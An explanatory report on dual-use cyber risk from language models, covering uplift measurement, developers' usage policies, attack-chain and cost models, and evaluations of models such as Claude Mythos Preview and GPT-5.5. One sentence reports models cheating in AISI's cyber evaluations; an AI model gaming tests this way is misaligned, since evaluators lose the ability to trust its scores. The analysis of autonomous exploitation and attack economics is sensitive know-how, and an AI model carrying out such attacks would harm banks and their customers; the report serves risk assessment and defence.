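# Dual-use risk from language models: cyberattacks, financial crime and the debate over capability uplift

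## Dual use, uplift, and the difference between knowledge and operational help

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text and code. They answer questions and write software, and when connected to tools they can work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Security specialists use them to find weaknesses in computer systems so that the owners can repair them. Criminals and state hackers can use them to find the same weaknesses and break in, and fraudsters can use them to write to victims. All of these uses matter to banks and payment firms, which run a lot of software, much of it shared, and hold other people's money.

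A capability is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a bank's payment program might contain a vulnerability, a flaw that could let someone do what the owner does not permit, such as approving a transfer without authority. An engineer at the bank and a thief with a copy of the code could both ask a model to find the flaw, and the same answer would help both. Their actions would differ only afterwards, when the engineer writes a repair and the thief writes an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses a very similar example to explain its access rules, and concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered people working in good faith.

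Most security work can serve both defence and attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), lists vulnerability discovery, automated code review, deciding which repairs come first, and penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with the owner's consent to test its defences. Attackers can use all of these too. This dual use predates AI. When security researchers first ran fuzzers (programs that feed software random input until it crashes) at scale, people worried that attackers would find flaws faster. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues, who work at the AI developer Anthropic, expect language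 models to eventually favour defenders too, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

### Who attacks, and what they want from a bank

A threat actor is a person or group that attacks or defrauds others. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes state services that want intelligence, disruption or strategic advantage; organised criminal groups that want money; firms that spy on competitors; and individuals who act for profit, notoriety or a cause. Few of them need to do everything themselves, because a black market sells stolen passwords, ready-made hacking tools and zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

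These actors may want to take money directly from a financial institution, through false transfers or by deceiving customers into paying. They may want data to sell or to use in a later fraud. They may want a ransom, usually for unlocking files or keeping stolen records private. Or they may want to stop the institution from working. Disruption earns a thief little, but it can suit a hostile state. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that payment and trading platforms attract anyone who hopes to do large-scale economic damage, because so many other firms depend on them.

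Whatever the aim, an attacker has to complete a sequence of stages called the attack chain. An intruder learns about the target, gains a foothold, extends that access to the systems that matter, and then takes, locks or destroys something. A fraudster has to choose a victim, make contact, win trust, obtain the payment and move it out of reach. Failure at any stage can end the attempt, so a tool that makes one stage effortless may change the outcome very little if the attacker would still fail at another.

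### Uplift as a comparison

That a model can help an attacker does not settle how much it helps. Search engines help attackers too. Capability uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system, compared with the best tools they would otherwise have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, set the harmful kind against a specific baseline: the open documents, search engines and ordinary software that anyone can already get. They want experimenters to measure three things: how people do with those ordinary tools, how the model does alone, and how people do with the model. Their main figure is a ratio,

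U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it),

so that U = 1 means the model added nothing.

Some invented numbers show how much U depends on the set-up. If 10 of 100 novices complete a practice intrusion with a search engine and free tools, and 30 of 100 complete it with a model, U is 3. If the model also succeeds in 30 of 100 runs by itself, the novices contributed nothing beyond passing on its work. Vaccaro and colleagues would detect this by dividing the joint score by the better of the two solo scores (30 ÷ 30 = 1). For professionals who improve from 80 to 88 on the same exercise, U is 1.1. U for the novices also depends on what the comparison group can use. It rises to 15 if that group has no internet access and only 2 succeed, and falls to 1.2 if the group has last year's free model and 25 succeed, although the model being tested is the same in both cases.

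A figure for uplift therefore means little unless its author specifies whom the model helps, which model it is, what the task is, and what the person would have used instead. Each of these involves further choices. Specifying the model, for example, includes stating whether its safeguards are on, what tools it has, how much computing time it gets and how much practice the user has had with it. The alternative is even harder to specify, because a criminal group with money can hire a specialist or buy a working tool. An experiment that gives its comparison group only a search engine will tend to overstate what the model adds for such a group, though it may be about right for a teenager with no budget.

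The ratio also has weaknesses. It treats a rise from 1 success in 100 to 5 as equal to a rise from 20 to 100. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend it partly because it has no units and can be compared across tasks, but that works only for measures with a true zero, such as speed, and not for scores on a judge's five-point scale. Where nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which they interpret as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible for the user. In a small trial that warning could easily be false, because zero successes among twenty people is compatible with a true success rate above one in ten.

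Institutions also disagree about what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, benign or not. The UK government's AI institute uses the word for help to bad actors with harmful real-world tasks. Anthropic has used it mostly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without defining how to measure it. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean one model's improvement over an earlier one, a comparison that does not involve people. Two reports of "significant uplift" may therefore measure different things. Even a well-run trial provides evidence only about its particular combination of people, task and model.

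Some developers do spell out the comparison. One safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its threshold for cyberattacks at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a moderately skilled person, roughly someone with an undergraduate's grasp of the subject, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. This threshold specifies a person, a task and a baseline, but it doesn't define "material".

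It also matters whether a model makes attackers faster or gives them new abilities. In OpenAI's October 2025 report on the misuse it had detected, Nimmo (2025) wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from the company's models. The finding predates the models of 2026, but the distinction still holds. Speed matters most to groups that already know how to attack but lack time, while a new ability matters most to people who could not otherwise have attacked at all. Whether either gain raises the marginal risk, the risk beyond what existing tools already create, depends on the rest of the attack chain and on the defenders.

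### From general knowledge to operational help

Developers and their critics often speak as if a model either helps an attacker or refuses. In practice the help comes in degrees.

| What the model does | Why a defender asks | Why an attacker asks |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how a type of flaw or fraud works | To train staff or write rules | To learn the trade |
| Analyses code, logs or documents that the user supplies | To check the firm's own software | To look for a way in |
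| Fits advice to a named institution, system or person | To plan a test that the owner has agreed to | To plan a break-in or a scam |
| Acts on the target's systems, or deals with the victim | To run the agreed test | To carry out the attack |

A language model provides general knowledge when it explains a subject, and operational help when it tailors advice to the user's situation or acts on the user's behalf. Analyzing material the user supplies falls between the two, because which one it is depends on whose material it is and what the user does with the result.

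The user has less left to do further down the table. Someone who has read a good explanation of a flaw still has to find a real instance of it, work out how to reach it and get the exploit to run, and most attempts can fail at any of these steps. Alternatives to the model also become scarcer. Textbooks and search engines already explain types of fraud well, so a model's explanation adds little, but the usual substitute for tailored advice is a skilled person's time. Uplift should therefore tend to be larger toward the bottom of the table.

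Severity does not follow the same order, though. Someone who asks a model to analyse widely used open-source software has not named a target or accessed anyone's system. But if the analysis finds a zero-day vulnerability, every bank that runs the software is open to attack at once. Adrian and colleagues see shared weaknesses like this as the main danger to the financial system, because faster discovery could expose them at many institutions together.

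Developers sort requests by different criteria. In describing access to GPT-5.5, OpenAI separates work such as code review and malware analysis from penetration testing, in which the tester has to show in a controlled setting that a flaw can be exploited. That division follows the table fairly closely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanied the model, sorts requests by how often honest people make them. Finding vulnerabilities is ordinary dual use because benign requests are frequent. Developing exploits is high-risk dual use because some requests are benign but a hostile user could do serious harm. Writing a computer worm is prohibited because almost nobody has a good reason to ask for one.

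All such lines blur in practice, because defenders do legitimate work at every level, including the last. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) loosens the safeguards for security professionals whose identity the company has checked. Its highest tier is for teams authorized to attack critical systems, such as interbank transfer infrastructure, in order to test them. Refusing every request in the bottom row would shut those teams out.

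Requests that look harmless individually can also add up to a plan, and the developer may never see all of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other conventional tools, and may use different companies' models at different points in an operation. Each company then sees only some of the requests, which might have come from anyone.

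Agents are the hardest case for the distinction between knowledge and operational help, because they do the work instead of describing it. Chatbots left some protection in place, since an unskilled user could receive a correct explanation and be unable to act on it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw in a piece of software and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The episode shows that an agent can make the user's own security knowledge unnecessary. It does not measure what an outsider with a customer account could do, because the engineers worked for the developer and had free access to the model and colleagues who build tools around it.

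### How three developers word the line

The published rules of the large developers leave the subject of hacking open and forbid certain uses of it. They word the prohibition differently.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, bars users from looking for or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorization. They may do so on systems they own or operate, with the owner's consent, or within a programme that invites outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic (2025) added the section on computer systems, which contains these rules, in September 2025 because of rapid advances in agents, and the current policy makes users answerable for what their agents do. It lists financial systems among the critical systems that users may not enter without authorization. A separate section on fraud bans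 content for scams and phishing (messages that pose as coming from someone the victim trusts) and forged financial records. The fraud section has no exception for authorized security work like the one in the section on computer systems, so the policy less clearly permits a bank to create imitation phishing messages for staff training than to have its own network attacked.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, are shorter. They ban users from damaging or breaking into systems that belong to someone else, extend that ban to "malicious or abusive cyber activity", and separately prohibit fraud, scams and impersonation. The cyber ban depends on who owns the system and, through the word "malicious", on the user's intent. OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners, case by case.

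Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the three and mainly restricts content. Users may not generate or distribute material that facilitates phishing, malware, fraud or the disruption of other people's infrastructure, though Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This wording suits a chatbot that produces text better than an agent that takes many actions and produces almost no text.

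A model cannot determine ownership, consent or intent from the request. The engineer and the thief from the payment example can submit the same code with the same claim to own it. Developers must therefore enforce their rules indirectly, through measures such as automated filters that react to the type of request and checks on who the customer is. These measures produce errors. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy, and warns even its verified professionals that the filters will sometimes stop work the company allows.

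### Why better coding and reasoning bring cyber skill

Much of this difficulty would disappear if a developer could build a model that writes excellent software and has no talent for breaking it. Anthropic's experience suggests that leaving hacking off the list of training goals is not enough. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that proved so capable at finding and exploiting unknown flaws that Anthropic released it only to selected partners. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Carlini and colleagues wrote. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. (Adrian and colleagues quote the passage and credit it to the system card; it stands in the technical post that Anthropic published the same day.)

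The explanation is plausible given what the work involves. To repair a program, a model has to work out what the code does with input its author never considered and compare that with what the author intended. The difference between the two is the vulnerability. Flaws that have survived years of review are seldom visible in a single line, so finding them requires reasoning about several conditions at once. An exploit is itself a piece of software, so writing one takes programming skill. An autonomous agent can also keep working after a failed attempt by reading the error message and trying again.

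Aldasoro and colleagues add another reason why attacks suit these models better than many other kinds of work. Each stage of an attack produces logs, code or error messages that a model can read, and it is quickly clear whether the stage succeeded. Models learn and perform best under these conditions. By contrast, a mistake in a merger contract drafted by a model may go unnoticed for years. Defenders get the same fast feedback when they hunt for intruders or test a repair.

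The by-product account needs some qualification. "Not explicitly" describes the developer's aim and leaves open what the training data contained. Anthropic's system card lists public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data, and a collection that broad almost certainly included writing about security. Offensive and defensive skills also don't improve at the same rate. Only a month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had described its previous model as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, so defenders can hold an advantage for a while and then lose much of it in one release.

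Developers also build cyber skill on purpose. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. It was also the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on OpenAI's internal risk scale, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later released a version of GPT-5.5 that it had made more capable at authorized security work and less likely to refuse it.

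Language models' cyber skills have improved quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested these skills since 2023, observed in April 2026 that the best models of two years earlier could barely manage beginners' tasks, while Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests. If general progress is enough to produce such skill, any company competing to sell the best programming assistant should expect its models to acquire it, including companies with no interest in security and those that publish their models for anyone to run and alter.

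## Theory: when does AI help make an attack succeed or pay?

A company that publishes a model for anyone to run and alter cannot take it back, so it has to judge the risk before release. By early 2024 researchers disagreed sharply about how much such open-weight models helped criminals. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that the two sides were often analysing different parts of the problem. Most studies showed that an open model could produce something harmful, but not that people would struggle to get the same thing from a search engine, an older program or a closed commercial model. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging marginal risk, the risk an open model adds compared with those alternatives, and tried out a six-step procedure for doing so on automated vulnerability detection.

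1. Name the threat, including who attacks, how, and with what resources. Here the attacker could be anyone from a lone hacker to a state service.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers and free kits for penetration testing.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them. Firms layer their protections so that one flaw does not open everything, scan their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
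4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for flaws with one. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a provider cannot easily tell a hostile search from an honest one.
5. Work out how easily defenders could adapt. Language models had already extended the reach of a widely used fuzzer and helped analysts understand malware.
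6. State the assumptions. Defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would pay to use them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for vulnerability detection. The same six steps gave a considerable marginal risk for faked sexual images, so the method does not always favour release. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. They took this as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the studies were wrong. Their rating for vulnerability detection no longer holds up well, because models such as Mythos Preview have undermined the last assumption in the list.

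The idea spread. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a large international panel of experts, recorded a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right test for open release. OpenAI applied the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which compared its planned open model with models already available, including three open ones from Chinese developers. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene after releasing the model.

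Critics have mostly objected to how these comparisons are done in practice. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools, and a comparison made at release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users can later train the protections out of a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open over closed models as unknown. The baseline also moves with each release. If every new model may be slightly more dangerous than those already available, ten releases that each add 5 per cent to the risk will raise it by 63 per cent without any one of them looking alarming. Kapoor and colleagues themselves warn that their procedure does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought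 of.

### Multiplying the stages

To estimate marginal risk, an analyst has to convert help with a task into a change in the attacker's chances. In the simplest model an attack has n stages, all of them must succeed, and the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each. The whole attack then succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If an AI system raises the chance at one stage to 90 per cent, the attack succeeds 5.6 per cent of the time, which is less than double. If it raises the chance at all five stages to 90 per cent, the attack succeeds 59 per cent of the time, almost 19 times as often as without the AI system.

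The benefit also depends on which stage improves. Improving a stage that already works with probability p multiplies the overall chance of success by at most 1/p, so attackers gain little from help with stages they already do well. An attack with four stages at 0.9 and one at 0.05 again has about a 3 per cent chance of success. Making one of the easy stages certain adds less than half a percentage point, while raising the hard one to 0.5 makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed. Even a mediocre model can therefore matter a lot if it helps with the one stage a gang could not do.

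*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes "uplift", where a person works with a model, from "autonomy", where the model runs the whole attack. Autonomy worries people more because an agent that handles every stage can improve at all of them in one release, and because gains in reliability compound across steps. In a 32-step attack, raising the success rate of each step from 95 to 99 per cent raises the share of attempts that succeed from 19 to 72 per cent. Aldasoro and colleagues accordingly say the turning point comes when a model can reliably link steps with little supervision, rather than when it first finds an exploit.

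Real stages are not independent, however, and ignoring this can produce large errors. Suppose an attacker has a 0.8 chance of passing each of the five stages at half of all banks, which have weak defences, and a 0.2 chance at the other half, which have strong ones. The average at every stage is still 0.5. But the average chance of completing an attack is (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ÷ 2, or about 16 per cent, with nearly all the successes at the weak banks. This is about five times the estimate that assumes independence.

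Dependence between stages can also hurt the attacker, since a clumsy entry that sets off an alarm makes every later stage harder. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) account for this by asking experts how likely each stage is to succeed given that the attacker has completed the one before. These conditional probabilities can validly be multiplied. But the model still treats each stage as a pass or a fail, and they acknowledge that an intruder may get through while leaving traces that cause trouble later. Attackers can also try again or take another route. If two independent ways in each work half the time, the chance of entry is 75 per cent, and an agent that doesn't tire can make the extra attempts with little added effort from the attacker.

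### When an attack pays

A thief also needs the attack to be worth the money. If V is the gain from success and C is the cost of an attempt, the expected profit is

P × V − C,

and the attempt pays only if P is greater than C/V. At a 3.1 per cent chance and a gain of 200,000 dollars, the expected return is about 6,250 dollars. An attacker who has to hire a specialist for 20,000 dollars should stay at home. One who can make the attempt for 500 dollars should make it as often as possible, even though 97 per cent of the attempts will fail. Cost decides the matter, and AI can change the cost without improving the odds at all. (The same condition governs phishing, where each message costs almost nothing.)

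Aldasoro and colleagues estimated this cost in July 2026. They estimate that a full attack chain uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text and code that providers charge for, and multiply that number by current prices. The last column below compares their estimates with the hypothetical gain of 200,000 dollars.

| Model | Token cost of one attempt | Success rate needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
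| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–10,000 | 2.5–5% |
| Other frontier models | about a fifth of that | 0.5–1% |
| The cheapest models | as little as $50–100 | 0.025–0.05% |

These figures cover only the cost of tokens. They don't show that a 50-dollar model could complete the chain, and if it never succeeds, the 50 dollars are wasted. The relevant figure is the cost per success, C/P, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. A cheap model that costs 100 dollars an attempt and works once in 100 attempts costs 10,000 dollars per success. An expensive one that costs 7,500 dollars an attempt and works half the time costs 15,000. The cheap model is therefore better for a criminal with thousands of possible victims, while the expensive one is better for someone who wants to get into one particular bank.

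Aldasoro and colleagues also don't explain where the 100 million tokens come from. The AI Security Institute allowed the same number for each attempt on a simulated company network, so the figure may reflect the limit of a test more than the needs of a real attack. The estimate leaves out the cost of servers, stolen passwords and money laundering, as well as the risk of prison. And because the release of Mythos Preview was restricted, a criminal could not simply have bought it at the listed price. For a state service that wants intelligence or disruption, V is not a sum of money, so the condition is of little use.

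Before AI, much of the cost of an attack came from preparation. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or highly skilled. To find those stages, they asked ten of Google's offensive security specialists what a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI, including the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. They converted working time into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called any phase that accounted for at least a tenth of the total a bottleneck.

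Weaponisation, the building of the attack tools, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and accounted for 36 per cent of the cost on average, or 206,700 dollars. Reconnaissance came next at 19 per cent. On these estimates, an attacker whose AI system made weaponisation free would still have to pay nearly two-thirds of the total cost. The dollar averages can depend heavily on a single case. The final phase, in which the attacker steals or destroys something, averages 525,000 dollars with the SolarWinds espionage campaign included and 16,500 without it. The estimates also value attackers' labour at Google salaries, which criminals do not pay themselves.

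An attacker pays to build a tool once and can reuse it on many victims. Suppose the tool costs 206,700 dollars, as in the Google estimate, and each attempt costs another 1,000, with the same 3.1 per cent chance of success and 200,000-dollar gain as before. Each target then yields an average of 5,250 dollars after the cost of the attempt, so the attacker needs 40 targets to break even. If AI cuts the building cost to 10,000 dollars, the attacker needs only two. Being able to reuse a tool makes flaws in widely shared software especially attractive, which is one reason supervisors worry about correlated failures across banks.

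### Attack against defence

These calculations assume that defenders don't change, but in practice defenders use the same models. The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that making it easier to search for weaknesses can favour attackers even if both sides adopt AI equally fast. If a bank has 200 systems and each has a 1 per cent chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is 87 per cent. Halving the chance for each system only reduces this to 63 per cent.

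Once inside, however, the intruder must still succeed at every later step, and the defender needs to stop only one of them, which is why defences are layered. The familiar saying that an attacker needs only one way in therefore describes the edge of the network better than the whole attack.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) gives more specific reasons why attackers should gain more in the short term. The capabilities are dual-use, so improving them for defence also helps attackers. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools, because a failed attack does them little harm and they can try again. Defenders have to test automatic patches before installing them, because a patch that breaks a payment system is a disaster. Installing patches is also slow, and Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. Attackers can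 use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it.

Guo and colleagues also put the argument into equations, in which an attack's chance of success rises with the attacker's spending and falls with the defender's. They conclude that attackers will gain at first because an extra dollar spent on attack will change the odds more than an extra dollar spent on defence. Their conclusion depends on this difference, which they infer from the asymmetries just described without measuring either side. They also assume, for simplicity, that anything left undefended is certain to be lost.

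Defenders also have advantages. A firm can examine its own source code before anyone else sees it, while outsiders often have to work from the finished program. Developers can give defenders early access to new models. Most importantly, an attacker can exploit a flaw only until someone fixes it, and the fix stops every attacker from using that flaw wherever it is installed. Guo and colleagues, much like Carlini and colleagues, expect these advantages, together with software that has mathematical proofs of its security, to shift the balance towards defenders in the long run. Adrian and colleagues are less confident that defence will catch up, because using AI well in defence takes good data, integrated systems and sound management, which many firms and countries lack.

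Fixing flaws protects a program more when attackers and defenders find the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its owner finds and fixes 90. An attacker who finds ten of the original 100 at random still has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that the owner missed. But if both sides run similar models that turn up the same flaws first, the owner will already have fixed most of the attacker's ten. Guo and colleagues hypothesize that the randomness of AI output leads the two sides to find different flaws.

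The argument that AI helps attackers in the short term seems stronger than the argument that it helps defenders in the long term. The first rests largely on how slowly organisations install patches. The second holds only if defenders remove serious flaws faster than new code adds them, and nobody has shown that they will.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, have made the most detailed attempt to combine these elements. They calculate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

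number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Modest changes add up quickly in such a formula. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the harm increases fivefold.

They built nine scenarios, from an amateur who redirects invoices to espionage by a leading state. Six concern the class of targets that includes banks. For each scenario, they estimated the harm if AI gave attackers no real help, using the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These specialists gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, they used a language model,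 Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented experts.

With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. No single factor drove the increases, and novices did not consistently gain more than professionals. Harm fell in the other two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, and the humans predicted a much larger increase in harm, sometimes more than ten times as large.

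Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Even the count of seven out of nine is weak evidence, because they selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model and that defenders do not respond, which both push the estimates up. But they leave out entirely new kinds of attack and do not model rare catastrophes separately. The work has also dated quickly, because one of its two benchmarks was about half solved when they calculated the estimates, and Mythos Preview had a perfect score on it by April 2026.

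Few of the inputs to any of these calculations are measurements.

| Input | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models' scores on hacking tasks | Measured | The tasks are artificial |
| Attempts to use AI in attacks | Counted: over 12,000 cases in Google's records, which Rodriguez and colleagues used | A case shows that someone tried AI, not that it helped |
| Token cost of an attack | Known prices, estimated quantity | Ignores success and other expenses |
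| Number of past attacks and their damage | Partly recorded | Victims hide losses, and failed attacks go unseen |
| Cost of each phase | Guesses by ten Google specialists | Small group, unusual salaries |
| Chance of success at each stage without AI | Estimates from sparse data and expert review | Almost no public data on failures |
| Effect of AI on each factor | Guesses by nine specialists for one scenario, and by a language model for eight | No observed outcomes to check them against |

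The last row matters most because it gives the uplift. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends the guesses as a starting point because there is too little history of AI-enabled attacks to calculate frequencies, and because American nuclear regulators have long used expert judgement in the same way. It predicts that model tests and human trials will replace much of the guesswork. Murray and colleagues agree that trials would be better but note that nobody can run a realistic one with elite state hackers, or with a model that does not exist yet.

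## Tests of models working alone on hacking tasks

Scores on hacking tasks are among the few inputs to a risk estimate that researchers can measure directly and repeatedly. Researchers give a model tools and a target, then check whether it reaches a preset goal without help. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the first successes on expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years' experience, to 2025. In 2023, models could complete only apprentice-level tasks. By mid-2026, the strongest models could solve most of the expert-level tasks, and testers were running out of problems hard enough to distinguish one model from another.

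### How testers build and score the tasks

Capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking competitions. A tester plants a flaw in a small system and hides a token behind it, so anyone who produces the token has presumably used the flaw. Cybench, a public set, has 40 tasks from four competitions. AISI keeps its own suite private. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026, covering web attacks, cryptography, finding vulnerabilities, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the suite's four tiers of difficulty. The lowest tier requires a technical background but little security knowledge. The next three require roughly one to three years, three to ten years, and more than ten years of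 experience in the field.

Each of these tasks tests one skill, while a cyber range, a simulated network, tests whether a model can combine many skills. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the company's networks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Testers record how many steps a model completes and how often it finishes the whole attack.

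Exploit benchmarks test models on known flaws in real software. CyberGym has 1,507 of them. The model receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program but not the repaired version. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for 16 capabilities, the highest being arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can make the program run any instructions.

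The scoring rules differ more than the headline percentages suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the rules for about fifteen benchmarks. AISI averages over single attempts, while OpenAI counts one of its internal ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

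1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

so a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time scores 10 per cent under the first rule and 81 per cent under the second. The second rule suits an attacker who can fail 15 times without anyone noticing.

Automatic scoring can also reward cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model captured a token before concluding that it used the skill the task was meant to test.

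### How much a model may spend

Every test limits how long the model can work, usually by counting tokens. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each task in its two easier tiers, 50 million in the two harder ones and 100 million on the range. These limits used to matter little, because older models got stuck early and gained almost nothing from more time. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, found that this changed with the models of late 2025. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no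 model could complete the attack.

The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised that to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These results all used a limit of 2.5 million tokens a task. At 50 million, the horizon of the best models rises from about two hours to 14, and the trend over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper. The human times are rough because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

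These runs are cheap. AISI paid an average of about 10 dollars per attempt with a 50-million-token limit. A full 100-million-token run on the range cost roughly 85 dollars with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Aldasoro and colleagues' estimate implies a cost of 1,000 to 2,000 dollars for the same number of tokens with frontier models other than Mythos Preview. The difference is probably due to an agent resending its growing history at every step, since providers charge much less for text they have just processed. If so, attackers can break even with far lower success rates than that estimate suggests, at least with the models available to them.

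### Expert tasks and a 32-step attack

AISI has published two figures for Mythos Preview on the expert tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave 73 per cent in April 2026, and many press reports repeat that figure. AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, and Digital Watch relayed a comparison from that test with Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent, GPT-5.5 at 71.4, GPT-5.4 at 52.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6. The figure for Mythos Preview most likely fell because AISI changed some tasks or repeated the runs between the two reports. The suite had grown to 96 tasks by July.

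The gap is small in any case. All four of the later percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If that was the setup, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72, and the difference between 73 and 68.6 per cent is five attempts. Three attempts in 105 is too small a difference to rank the models, although The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that GPT-5.5 "edged out" Anthropic's model.

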